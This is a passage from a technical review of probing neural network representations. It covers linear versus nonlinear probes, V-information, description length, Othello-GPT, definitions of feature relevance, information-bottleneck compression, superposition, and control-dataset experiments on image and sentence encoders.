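*z*(0,0) + *z*(1,1) = *z*(0,1) + *z*(1,0).

To get all four right, both scores on the left would have to be negative and both on the right positive, which is impossible. The rule "answer 1 if *a* + *b* is above 0.5" gets three right, failing only on (1, 1).

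Yet the best logistic regression extracts no information. Suppose its scores are −1 for (0,0) and +1 for the two mixed pairs. Because the scores are linear in the inputs, (1,1) must then score +3, so the probe is most confident on the one pair it gets wrong. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by always answering "50%". Setting all the weights to zero produces that 50% answer. The slope of the loss is zero there, and the loss is convex, so no other weights do better. The probe's V-information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

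A network with two hidden units solves the problem. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *a* + *b*) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). Then *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub> is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four pairs, which is the exclusive or of *a* and *b*.

| Best predictor of *a* XOR *b* from (*a*, *b*) | Accuracy | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 0 |
| Linear threshold, 75% confident in every answer | 75% | 0.19 |
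| Network with two hidden units | 100% | 1 |

The threshold rule does better than logistic regression because it can give its predicted label the same probability on both sides of its boundary. So even among linear methods, the amount of usable information depends on which predictors the family contains.

If a later layer computed *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, a logistic regression on that layer would extract the full bit. The mutual information would be 1 bit at both layers, but the linearly usable information would rise from 0 to 1 bit.

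### Description length

V-information measures how well the best predictor in a family does, but not how hard that predictor is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both together. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels. A good probe shortens the message, because labels it predicts confidently and correctly take few bits to send. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total includes the bits needed to convey it.

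Voita and Titov calculate that cost in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, at a lower price for weights that need little precision. The online code sends no weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With *K* possible labels and blocks ending at examples *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the length is

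*t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(labels in block *i* + 1 | their representations),

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks.

As an invented example, suppose that probes on two representations both eventually reach 90% accuracy at predicting tense on 10,000 balanced sentences. At that accuracy, encoding a label takes about 0.47 bits if the probe is 90% confident in each prediction. If the first probe reaches that accuracy after 100 examples, encoding all the labels takes about 100 + 9,900 × 0.47, or roughly 4,750 bits. If the second learns nothing until it has seen 5,000 examples, encoding them takes about 7,350 bits, a difference that final accuracy doesn't reflect.

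Description length corrected a misleading result from part-of-speech probing. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random tags, so its selectivity was negative. The variational code was 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. The probe predicted the random tags more accurately but had to be much more complicated to do so. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their description length was never shorter.

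Voita and Titov also found that description length usually separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On ELMo's first contextual layer, part-of-speech probes scored 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. The variational and online codes sometimes disagree, as they did on the second layer when the task was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but the online code was shorter for the trained one.

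In terms of description length, a feature is absent if the representations do not help encode its labels in fewer bits than label frequencies alone would allow. Whether a feature meets this definition depends on the family of probes and the amount of data. With ten times as many labels, a complicated probe might save more bits than it takes to describe the probe.

### Othello as an exclusive-or problem

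The dispute over Othello-GPT closely resembled the exclusive-or example. *Emergent World Representations* found that linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong at least 20% of the time, so it concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a "simple linear form".

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* compared the old labels with "mine", "yours" and "empty".

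| Probe on Othello-GPT | Labels | Accuracy at best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

For an occupied square, let *a* be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move, and let *b* be 1 on odd-numbered moves, when that player is black. The piece is white exactly when *a* XOR *b* is 1. A linear probe can recover *a* and can tell empty squares from occupied ones, but it can't tell black pieces from white ones. If the researchers had trained their linear probe for colour on odd-numbered moves only, it should have succeeded, because on those moves a piece is black exactly when it belongs to the player about to move.

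*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels also worked on other trained networks, even a single-layer Othello-GPT. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the addition.

The two original studies are consistent with each other. The representation contained complete information about the board, but a linear probe could recover little of the information about colour.

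### How large is the gap between linear and nonlinear readouts?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes measuring the probe gap, the accuracy of a nonlinear readout minus that of a linear one at the same layer. The tasks were simple completions, such as "Paris is the capital of". On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the best linear accuracy for geography was 28%, and the best nonlinear accuracy was 100%. For arithmetic at layer 18, linear accuracy was 0% and nonlinear accuracy was 88%.

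Billa interprets a large gap between the linear and nonlinear readouts as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the linear readout was the model's own output matrix applied to earlier layers, rather than a trained probe. That matrix normally converts the final layer into scores for the next token. When Billa trained a logistic regression, it classified with over 93% accuracy at every layer. A large gap therefore shows only that the answer is not yet in a form the output matrix can read, and a trained linear probe might still be able to read it. The nonlinear readout also did better on geography than the model, which completed only 60.1% of the prompts correctly, so the readout may have learned some of the geography on its own.

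Researchers who train both linear and nonlinear probes often find little or no difference in accuracy. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes matched nonlinear ones, recovering relations such as "above" and "left of" from a Llama 3.2 model almost perfectly. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes could raise accuracy but led to the same conclusions as linear ones.

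With few examples, a stronger probe can do worse than a linear one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for social bias in 72 settings with 300 examples each. It measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A multilayer probe beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only 4 settings, and a kernel method, another nonlinear classifier, did so in none. The linear probe detected bias in 69 settings, the multilayer probe in 53 and the kernel method in 46. Using a larger family of probes cannot reduce usable information here, so these losses come from having too little data to find the best probe in the family. Switching to a stronger probe after a linear one fails may therefore make a miss more likely.

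*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. It cites counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe can still work on some counterexamples. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, each lies furthest out in its own direction, so a linear classifier can identify the day. A linear probe trained to predict the day as a number from 1 to 7 would do badly, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers.

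### Does a strong probe learn the feature by itself?

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) states the main objection to using the strongest probe, which is that a probe able to approximate any function may produce a positive result through its own expressive power.

Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it. They are right if encoding is measured by mutual information. By the data processing inequality, a probe's output cannot contain more information about a feature than the representation does, so a probe that predicts tense correctly on new sentences must get that information from the representation. The probe for *a* XOR *b* combines the two itself, but it could not do so if *a* and *b* were missing from the representation.

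Their reply has a drawback, which they acknowledge. If encoding means mutual information, a perfect probe measures only how much information the sentence contains about the feature, and would give the same result for any network that preserves all of that information. They therefore urge researchers to study how easily a probe can extract a feature. V-information and description length both measure this, and the objection does apply to them, because both are meant to show how much of the processing needed to extract the feature the network has already done. Comparison with an untrained network helps to determine this, as it did for the nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT.

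The objection that a powerful probe may compute the feature itself is much weaker when the probe fails. If a powerful probe with plenty of data cannot predict tense, its failure is evidence that every simpler probe in the same family would fail too.

### Which definition suits which claim of absence

A claim that a feature is missing from a representation can mean that the vector carries no information about the feature, or that a certain family of probes cannot extract it. Mutual information is the right definition for the first meaning. The evidence then has to come from the architecture or from a direct comparison of representations, because a failed probe cannot put an upper limit on mutual information. V-information is the right definition for the second meaning, and a failed probe can support that claim if the researchers name the family and have enough data to find its best probe.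 Description length suits a claim that a feature is hard to learn from a representation with a given number of labels.

To judge whether a trained network lacks a feature, it is natural to consider what the network's own later layers could extract. Linear probes suit the final layer of a language model, because the output stage is nearly linear. They are too limited for earlier layers, because the layers that follow can compute nonlinear functions such as exclusive or, and the network may use a feature that a linear probe barely detects. To show that a feature is absent, researchers would need to find low usable information for a family of nonlinear probes across layers and positions.

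None of these quantities, measured on one trained network, shows that this kind of network cannot learn a feature. Mutual information can show this when an architecture maps different inputs to the same representation whatever its weights, as averaging word vectors does with sentences that differ only in word order. Decoder-only transformers almost surely give different texts different representations, so if they cannot learn some feature of a text, it must be because they cannot compute it in a usable form.

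## What it means for a feature to be relevant to a task

If a probe cannot find a feature, one explanation is that the main task did not need it. But a feature can be relevant to a task in at least four senses:

- The feature predicts the label. Knowing it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer.
- The feature adds information that the other features do not. Knowing it reduces uncertainty even for someone who already knows them.
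- The trained network uses the feature. Changing its encoding changes the network's output.
- A particular input calls for the feature. Given that input's other features, learning this one changes how likely each answer is.

Use depends on the trained network, while the other three senses depend only on the data.

### Four senses, two tasks

The mutual information between a feature *Z* and a label *Y*, *I*(*Z*; *Y*), measures how well the feature predicts the label. Conditional mutual information measures what the feature adds to the others:

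*I*(*Z*; *Y* | others) = *H*(*Y* | others) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*, others).

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. If the seven classes are equally common, colour provides log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 2.81 bits, of information about the label, which is enough to determine it. Shape provides the same information, so colour adds 0 bits once the shape is known, and every image can be classified without colour.

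The data cannot show which feature a network uses, because a network that relied on colour alone would do as well on these images as one that relied on shape alone. A researcher could distinguish the two networks by showing them a red trapezoid. Hermann and Lampinen found that a linear probe read colour more accurately than shape, but that result is about what the network encodes. Testing which feature it uses requires changing something, such as the input, and observing the output.

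For the sentence task, Ravichander and colleagues made a control dataset by keeping only the inference pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. The tense of the main verbs therefore never varies in this dataset, and a feature that never varies has no entropy, so it cannot reduce uncertainty about anything.

| Sense of relevance | Colour, when shape also gives the label | Tense, when every sentence is past |
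|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label | Yes, 2.81 bits | No, 0 bits |
| Adds to the other features | No, 0 bits | No, 0 bits |
| The network uses it | Depends on the network | Cannot help on this data, but possible |
| An input calls for it | None does | None does |

The network could still use tense in the sentence task, because changing the encoding of tense might change the output. But the network would not have been trained to respond to such a change in any particular way.

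### Why two zeros do not prove irrelevance

*A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) objects to keeping only features that provide unique information, because this rule would discard both of two redundant features. In the image task, colour and shape each add nothing once the other is known, but the task is impossible without at least one of them.

A feature can also add information without predicting the label by itself. Suppose that in an inference dataset the hypothesis follows exactly when its tense matches the premise's, and all four combinations of tenses are equally common. The premise's tense alone provides 0 bits about the answer, but it provides 1 bit to someone who already knows the hypothesis's tense. This is the exclusive-or problem again, but in the task instead of the representation.

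Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, explain both cases by dividing information into parts. Unique information comes from one feature only, shared information is available from either of two, and synergistic information is available only from both together. Then

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) = unique + shared

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | others) = unique + synergistic.

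All 2.81 bits in the image task are shared, while the 1 bit in the matching-tense task is synergistic. The two measures can be equal because the amounts of shared and synergistic information happen to match, so their agreement does not show that the features contribute independently.

A feature can matter to a task even when both measures are zero. Suppose that every premise in the matching-tense dataset also contains "yesterday" or "now", always in agreement with its verb. The premise's tense still predicts nothing alone, and now it adds nothing to the full set of other features, because the time word gives the same information. But a network that ignored both the tense and the time word could only guess. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) uses an example with this structure to distinguish two degrees of relevance. A strongly relevant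 feature adds information to the full set of other features, while a weakly relevant one adds information only to some smaller subset of them. Under the paper's definition, a feature is irrelevant only if it adds nothing to any subset of the others.

Whether a feature adds anything also depends on which other features it is compared with. If they included the complete text, no feature of the text could add anything, because a reader could already work it out from the text. Anyone who claims that tense adds nothing should therefore name the features they compared it with.

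### Relevance to a network and to a single input

A learner may use a feature that adds no information about the label beyond what the other features give. In one of John and colleagues' datasets, four features determined the label completely and a fifth matched it 75% of the time. Several decision-tree programs, which choose splits one feature at a time, still split on the fifth feature first. Selecting features before building the tree reduced one program's test error from 18.8% to zero.

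Neural networks can also rely more on the less informative of two features. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on data with an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract and a hard one that required an exclusive-or computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. Researchers therefore cannot tell from relevance in the data which features a network will learn to use.

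A feature can also be relevant to a dataset without being needed for every input. *I*(*Z*; *Y* | others) is an average over inputs, so it is above zero if the feature is needed for even one possible input. Suppose that tense decides between two otherwise equally likely answers in 1 of 100 inference pairs and makes no difference in the rest. Tense then adds 1 bit in that pair and 0.01 bits on average. A network that ignored it would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

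A network that processes both sentences together could compute tense only for the pairs that require it, so a probe tested on all pairs would score low even though the network uses tense. The inference networks described earlier encode each sentence separately. To get the rare pairs that depend on tense right, their encoder has to keep tense in every sentence whose partner might make it relevant.

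### A dataset may not need what the task needs

Everyday inference requires tense. For example, "the shop sold bread" does not imply "the shop sells bread." A network can do well on the past-tense dataset without making this distinction, because none of its pairs require it. If a probe then fails to find tense in the network, that is not evidence that inference can be done without tense.

Ravichander and colleagues built this gap into their dataset deliberately, but they warn that ordinary datasets have similar gaps. A dataset stands in for a task, but it may not require every ability that people expect the task to require, and it may reward features that the task does not need. In one of their artificial tasks, the hypothesis follows from the premise if both begin with the same letter. In one version, they also inserted the letter *c* into both strings whenever the hypothesis followed. The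 rule does not involve *c*, but a network could get every answer right by looking for it.

Researchers therefore have to check relevance in the network's training data. They can start by counting how often each label occurs with each value of the feature. Counting will miss cases like the matching tenses, so they should also compare models trained with and without the feature, in combination with different sets of other features. Even then, it is hard to isolate exactly which abilities most real datasets require, as Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge.

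The labels used for checking can also be wrong. Ravichander and colleagues' rule for identifying tense agreed with the labels in an existing probing dataset 89.4% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "past-tense" data. Tense may therefore have varied slightly and carried a little information about the answer.

### Does training compress irrelevant information?

Even if a feature is irrelevant in every sense, it does not follow that training removes it. The best-known argument that it does comes from the information bottleneck, a theory of how to summarise an input *X* while keeping what predicts *Y*. The best summary *R* minimises

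*I*(*X*; *R*) − β*I*(*R*; *Y*),

where β sets how much predictive information is worth relative to brevity. An ideal summary would keep nothing about the input that did not help to predict the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, proposed that ordinary training comes close to this ideal. They trained small networks to classify 4,096 possible input patterns and repeated the experiment with 50 random initialisations. To estimate information, they divided each neuron's range of activations into 30 equal bins and counted how often activations fell into each.

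Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. For a few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Then, over thousands more passes, they lost information about the input, though no part of the training procedure explicitly encouraged this. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small samples of the data. They argued that once the error is small, these updates behave like random noise and blur whatever the label does not depend on. If this were true of networks in general, we would have good reason to expect features irrelevant to the task to disappear.

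Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) replicated the result in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, then changed the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. They replaced it with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the ReLU layers' information about the input rose throughout training.

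Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to the binning. As weights grow during training, tanh pushes most activations close to −1 or 1. Nearly all of them then fall into the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to about 1 bit per neuron. But the network has no bins, so activations of 0.990 and 0.995 remain distinct. They also trained tanh networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, and saw the same compression. The randomness was therefore not its main cause.

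One experiment by Saxe and colleagues partly supports the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that determined the target and 70 that were pure noise. The network's total information about its input showed no compression phase, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones, not in a later phase. They measured information by adding a fixed amount of imaginary noise to the activations, so the fall means the irrelevant inputs became fainter relative to that noise, not necessarily that they vanished.

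Training can therefore compress irrelevant information, but the evidence does not support the claim that it generally removes all of it. Looking at how a particular feature affects the training error helps predict what happens to that feature.

### What the gradient does to an unneeded feature

Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would reduce the error. Take a feature *z* that is unrelated to the label and to everything else, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the network encodes it with strength *a*, and that the next layer reads it with weight *b*. The feature then adds *abz* to the output. This is pure noise, and it raises the average squared error by *a*<sup>2</sup>*b*<sup>2</sup>. The gradients are

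2*ab*<sup>2</sup> for the encoding and 2*a*<sup>2</sup>*b* for the reading weight.

If *b* is zero, both gradients are zero, whatever the value of *a*, so training on this error leaves the encoding unchanged. If neither *a* nor *b* is zero, training reduces the feature's effect on the output, but it can do so by shrinking mainly *a* or mainly *b*. With very small steps, *a*<sup>2</sup> − *b*<sup>2</sup> stays constant, so the starting values determine how much each one shrinks.

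| Start: encoding *a*, reading weight *b* | End: encoding *a*, reading weight *b* |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.1 | 0.995, 0 |
| 0.1, 1 | 0, 0.995 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In every row, the network ends up not using the feature. In the first row, it still encodes the feature almost as strongly as before, so a probe would find it. In the other two rows, the encoding fades towards zero.

Training can remove an encoding even when the encoding has no effect on the error. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks them by 0.01% per step and nothing opposes it, an unused encoding falls to 37% of its strength after 10,000 steps. A probe may still be able to read the weaker encoding by using larger weights, but other variation can obscure it more easily, and regularising the probe makes it harder to read.

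Limited capacity also affects how accurately probes can find a feature the task doesn't need. When Ravichander and colleagues reduced the size of their network's representations in the artificial task, probing accuracy for the unneeded letter fell, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. A smaller representation can hold fewer features without interference between them.

### Two features in one dimension

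*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this competition in networks small enough to analyse exactly. In the simplest case, a network must encode two independent features, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, in one number *h* and then reconstruct both. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature is dense if *p* is close to 1 and sparse if *p* is close to 0.

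The error on each feature is squared and multiplied by an importance weight, which represents how much the task depends on it. Let the weights be 1 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.1 for *x*<sub>2</sub>. The network has three natural options:

1. It can keep *x*<sub>1</sub> and drop *x*<sub>2</sub>, so that *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub>. Its best guess for *x*<sub>2</sub> is then always the mean, *p*/2, and the loss is 0.1 times the variance of *x*<sub>2</sub>, or 0.1(*p*/3 − *p*<sup>2</sup>/4).
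2. It can keep *x*<sub>2</sub> and drop *x*<sub>1</sub>. The loss is ten times as large, because *x*<sub>1</sub> is ten times as important.
3. It can store both in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. It reconstructs *x*<sub>1</sub> as max(0, *h*) and *x*<sub>2</sub> as max(0, −*h*). This is perfect unless both features are active. When both are, each reconstruction is too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. Both are active with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>, so the loss is 1.1*p*<sup>2</sup>/6.

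| Probability *p* that a feature is active | Drop *x*<sub>2</sub> | Drop *x*<sub>1</sub> | Store both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0083 | 0.083 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.0104 | 0.104 | 0.046 |
| 0.16 | 0.0047 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
| 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.031 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 0.00033 | 0.0033 | 0.00002 |

When the features are dense, dropping the less important one gives the lowest loss. Below *p* = 0.16, storing both gives a lower loss because they are rarely active together and so rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues call this sharing of dimensions superposition. They also trained such networks across a range of importance and sparsity, and found a similarly sharp switch between dropping the extra feature and storing it.

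A probe's accuracy on *x*<sub>2</sub> would change with the network's solution, even though the task's weight on *x*<sub>2</sub> stays at 0.1. At *p* = 0.5 the network drops *x*<sub>2</sub>, so *h* carries no information about it and no probe can do better than chance. At *p* = 0.1 the network stores both features, and the rule "*x*<sub>2</sub> is active if *h* is negative" is right 99.5% of the time, compared with 90% for always answering "inactive".

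Both features in this example become rarer together, so it does not show that rare features generally survive better than common ones. When features in the same network differ in frequency, a common one contributes to the error more often. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to be better represented in toy networks with 1,000 features. Most features were either almost fully represented or almost absent, and changing the weight decay changed how much superposition occurred.

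If *x*<sub>2</sub> has no importance, dropping it adds no error, while storing both features adds an error of *p*<sup>2</sup>/6 because *x*<sub>2</sub> interferes with *x*<sub>1</sub>. Limited space therefore favors dropping an unneeded feature, though only weakly if the feature is rare. With a second dimension, the two features need not interfere, and the error would be the same whether or not the network kept *x*<sub>2</sub>.

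### Relevance for language models

A language model's main task is to predict the next token in text of every kind, so nearly any feature of the text helps with some predictions. Tense helps predict the next verb, and the colour of a car helps when a story mentions the car again. So when a probe fails to find a feature in a language model, the feature's irrelevance to the task is rarely a complete explanation.

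How much and how often a feature helps is more informative than whether it helps at all. Suppose a feature reduces a model's loss by 1 bit on one token in 10,000. The average reduction is only 0.0001 bits per token, but the feature helps on 100 million tokens in a trillion-token training set. Whether the model learns the feature depends on how hard it is to compute and what else competes for the same capacity.

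Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, revive the information-bottleneck account for language models. They followed the OLMo2 models through training and estimated how much information the models' representations contain about the preceding and following text. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information about the following text and then slowly compressed, as the theory predicts. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but compressed little afterwards. Across 47 models from several families, those closer to the theoretical optimum tended to do better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

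This extends the two-phase pattern well beyond the small networks of 2017, but it does not fully answer Saxe and colleagues' criticism. Conklin and colleagues' estimate softly assigns each vector to a set of random directions, which blurs small differences much as bins do. Since decoder-only transformers almost surely keep different prompts distinct, the compression can only mean that some differences become smaller, not that information is strictly lost. The estimate also does not show whether a particular feature, such as tense, becomes harder to read.

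Conklin and colleagues also distinguish predicting text from classifying images. An image and its label are different kinds of things, but earlier and later text come from the same source. They suggest that this makes it hard to compress one without compressing the other. The shared source also makes irrelevance harder to define, since a feature of the earlier text is often a feature of the later text.

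For a language model, it is often most useful to call a feature relevant to a particular input if predicting the next word depends on it. Tense matters for predicting the word after "Yesterday the children" but hardly matters after "the Statue of". A probe that reads only the vector at "of" may miss tense information that is easy to read from the model's vectors elsewhere in the same sentence.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, complicates the question of relevance because the model has been trained on two main tasks. Information about tense may be useless for the narrower task but remain from the original training, as it did in inference networks that started from pretrained word vectors. To explain why a probe for tense fails on a fine-tuned model, researchers would have to explain why the later training removed that information, since being useless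 for the narrower task would not be enough to remove it.

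## Experiments that change whether a task needs a feature

To test whether a feature is missing because the task did not need it, researchers can train the same architecture on two tasks, only one of which needs the feature, and then train the same kind of probe on both networks. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen did this with image classifiers, and Ravichander and colleagues did something similar with encoders for natural language inference. Both groups used networks that are small by current standards, and their results seem to conflict. Features that the task did not need became harder to decode from the image networks during training, but tense could be decoded from the sentence encoders equally well whether or not it could help with the task.

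### Networks trained on shape, texture or colour

Hermann and Lampinen made two sets of artificial images. In the Trifeature set, each image shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. In the Navon set, each image shows a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter, so the large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. In the first experiments, the Trifeature features were unrelated, so colour did not help a network identify the shape.

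They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image-recognition architectures, to name a single feature. They kept some values of the other features out of the training images, so a network trained on shape had to recognise triangles in colours it had never seen. Each feature had 7 values in the Trifeature tasks and 23 in the Navon tasks, so random guessing would be right 14.3% and 4.3% of the time, respectively. They then trained linear probes on the upper layers of the frozen networks. For each probe they tried 36 combinations of training settings and kept the best, so low scores are unlikely to be due to badly trained probes.

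Probes could already decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, though they decoded shape less accurately and texture least accurately. On the Navon images, they decoded both letters with more than 60% accuracy from that layer and about 25% accuracy from an untrained ResNet-50.

Training made the feature that the task needed easier to read than in the untrained network, unless its score was already perfect. The other features became harder to read, but their scores stayed above chance. This happened in both architectures and with both sets of images. A feature's probing score can therefore fall because the task does not need that feature.

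In the same experiment, shape is hard to read from an AlexNet trained on colour but easy to read from one trained on shape. The low score in the colour network therefore can't mean that AlexNet is unable to learn shape.

Part of the decline in probing accuracy may be unrelated to whether the task needs the feature. The unneeded features were easiest to decode from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and harder to decode from the fully connected layers after it, but accuracy also fell across these layers in the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the fully connected layers to 29 units each for the Trifeature images and 95 for the Navon images, and they leave the effect of width to future work. Low accuracy in those layers could therefore be partly due to their limited width.

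### Useful features that became harder to read

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features each determined the label, and one feature was always much easier to read than the other after training. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture, as in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, training even made shape harder to read from two of the layers, although shape alone was enough to classify every image. The low score for shape therefore did not show that shape was unrelated to the labels.

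Training can also make a feature harder to read when that feature partly predicts the label. In another experiment, one feature determined the label and a second one matched it with a probability that ranged from 0.1 (no correlation) to 0.9. The second feature's score stayed below the untrained baseline by roughly the same amount until the correlation was very high, and rose slightly above the baseline only at 0.9. Hermann and Lampinen had expected the feature to become easier to read as the correlation grew.

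In the most informative experiment for interpreting low scores, Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on 256 examples in which it could use either an easy feature or a hard one to predict the label. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros, with the easy feature in the first 16 digits and the hard one, an exclusive or of two digits, in the last 16. They kept the hard feature's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's. They then measured the network's reliance on each feature using test data in which the other feature did not help predict the label.

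When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on the hard one. But it relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

The hard feature scored low because an easier alternative was present, not because it was irrelevant to the task or because the model couldn't learn it. Following the hard feature alone would have given 90% accuracy, against 80% for the easy one, and the same architecture had learned the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias in language models, using description length to compare how easy the competing features are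 to extract.

A weak probe does not explain the low scores well either. Hermann and Lampinen trained nonlinear probes on 2,048 examples, and they did only a little better than linear ones. Yet the model probably still encoded some of the information needed to compute the hard feature. Probes could recover a single input digit with about 80% accuracy even when the feature it belonged to was useless. If a probe could recover both relevant digits that well, and its errors were independent, combining them would give the right exclusive or in 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 68%, of cases, so accuracy would be lower for the feature than for either digit.

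Probing accuracy also depends on the stage of training. In runs where the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time, probes on the untrained network decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard feature at chance. Accuracy for the easy feature first rose with training, then fell as the network learned the hard feature, but stayed above chance.

### Control datasets for sentence encoders

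The features of real sentences can't be adjusted independently, so Ravichander and colleagues filtered MultiNLI, an existing dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, using a parser to label each sentence. Besides the past-tense dataset described earlier, they made one in which every main clause had a singular subject and one in which every direct object was singular. In each case, they chose the feature value that left the most data.

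| Dataset | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 392,702 | 20,000 |
| Past tense only | 69,652 | 1,678 |
| Singular subject only | 102,452 | 2,584 |
| Singular object only | 43,178 | 1,060 |

A network trained on 70,000 pairs might differ from one trained on 393,000 simply because it had less training data, so Ravichander and colleagues compared each control dataset with a sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs of the same size. The feature could help with the task only in the ordinary sample, where it varies.

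The study trained four kinds of encoder on each dataset. One adds up the word vectors. The other three read the sentence in both directions with a recurrent network (a BiLSTM). Of these, one averages the network's states, one takes the largest value in each coordinate, and one keeps only the last state. The probe had one hidden layer of 200 units. Its training and test sets included both values of the feature, even when the encoder's training pairs had contained only one.

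Before interpreting the probes, they checked that the encoders did not need tense for the past-tense pairs. The averaging BiLSTM did no worse on these pairs when its training data had no contrast in tense between main verbs. It got 65.1% right after training on past-tense data and 63.5% after training on ordinary data, while always giving the most common answer would get 37.9%.

The table gives the probing accuracy for the averaging BiLSTM, where guessing would give 50%. "Pretrained" and "random" describe the word vectors that training started from.

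| Feature | Pretrained, feature could help | Pretrained, feature could not help | Random, feature could help | Random, feature could not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

In every row, probing accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between tasks where the feature could help and tasks where it could not. Across all the encoders, the largest difference for tense was two points, in the BiLSTM that kept only its last state. Starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones lowered accuracy by 19 to 20 points for tense and by about 10 to 12 points for the other two features. Most of the tense information that probes find in these encoders therefore comes from the pretrained vectors, and very little comes from the task's need for tense.

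### What a score of 63% says about incapacity

A researcher who saw only the 63% accuracy for tense with random word vectors might conclude that this kind of network cannot learn tense, since a probe can reach 83% on the same sentences.

The pretrained condition, a positive control for both the encoder and the probe, rules out one version of that claim. It used the same encoder design, kind of probe and probing sentences, and the probe scored 83%. So when the word vectors supply tense, the encoder can pass it on to its sentence vector, and the probe can decode it there.

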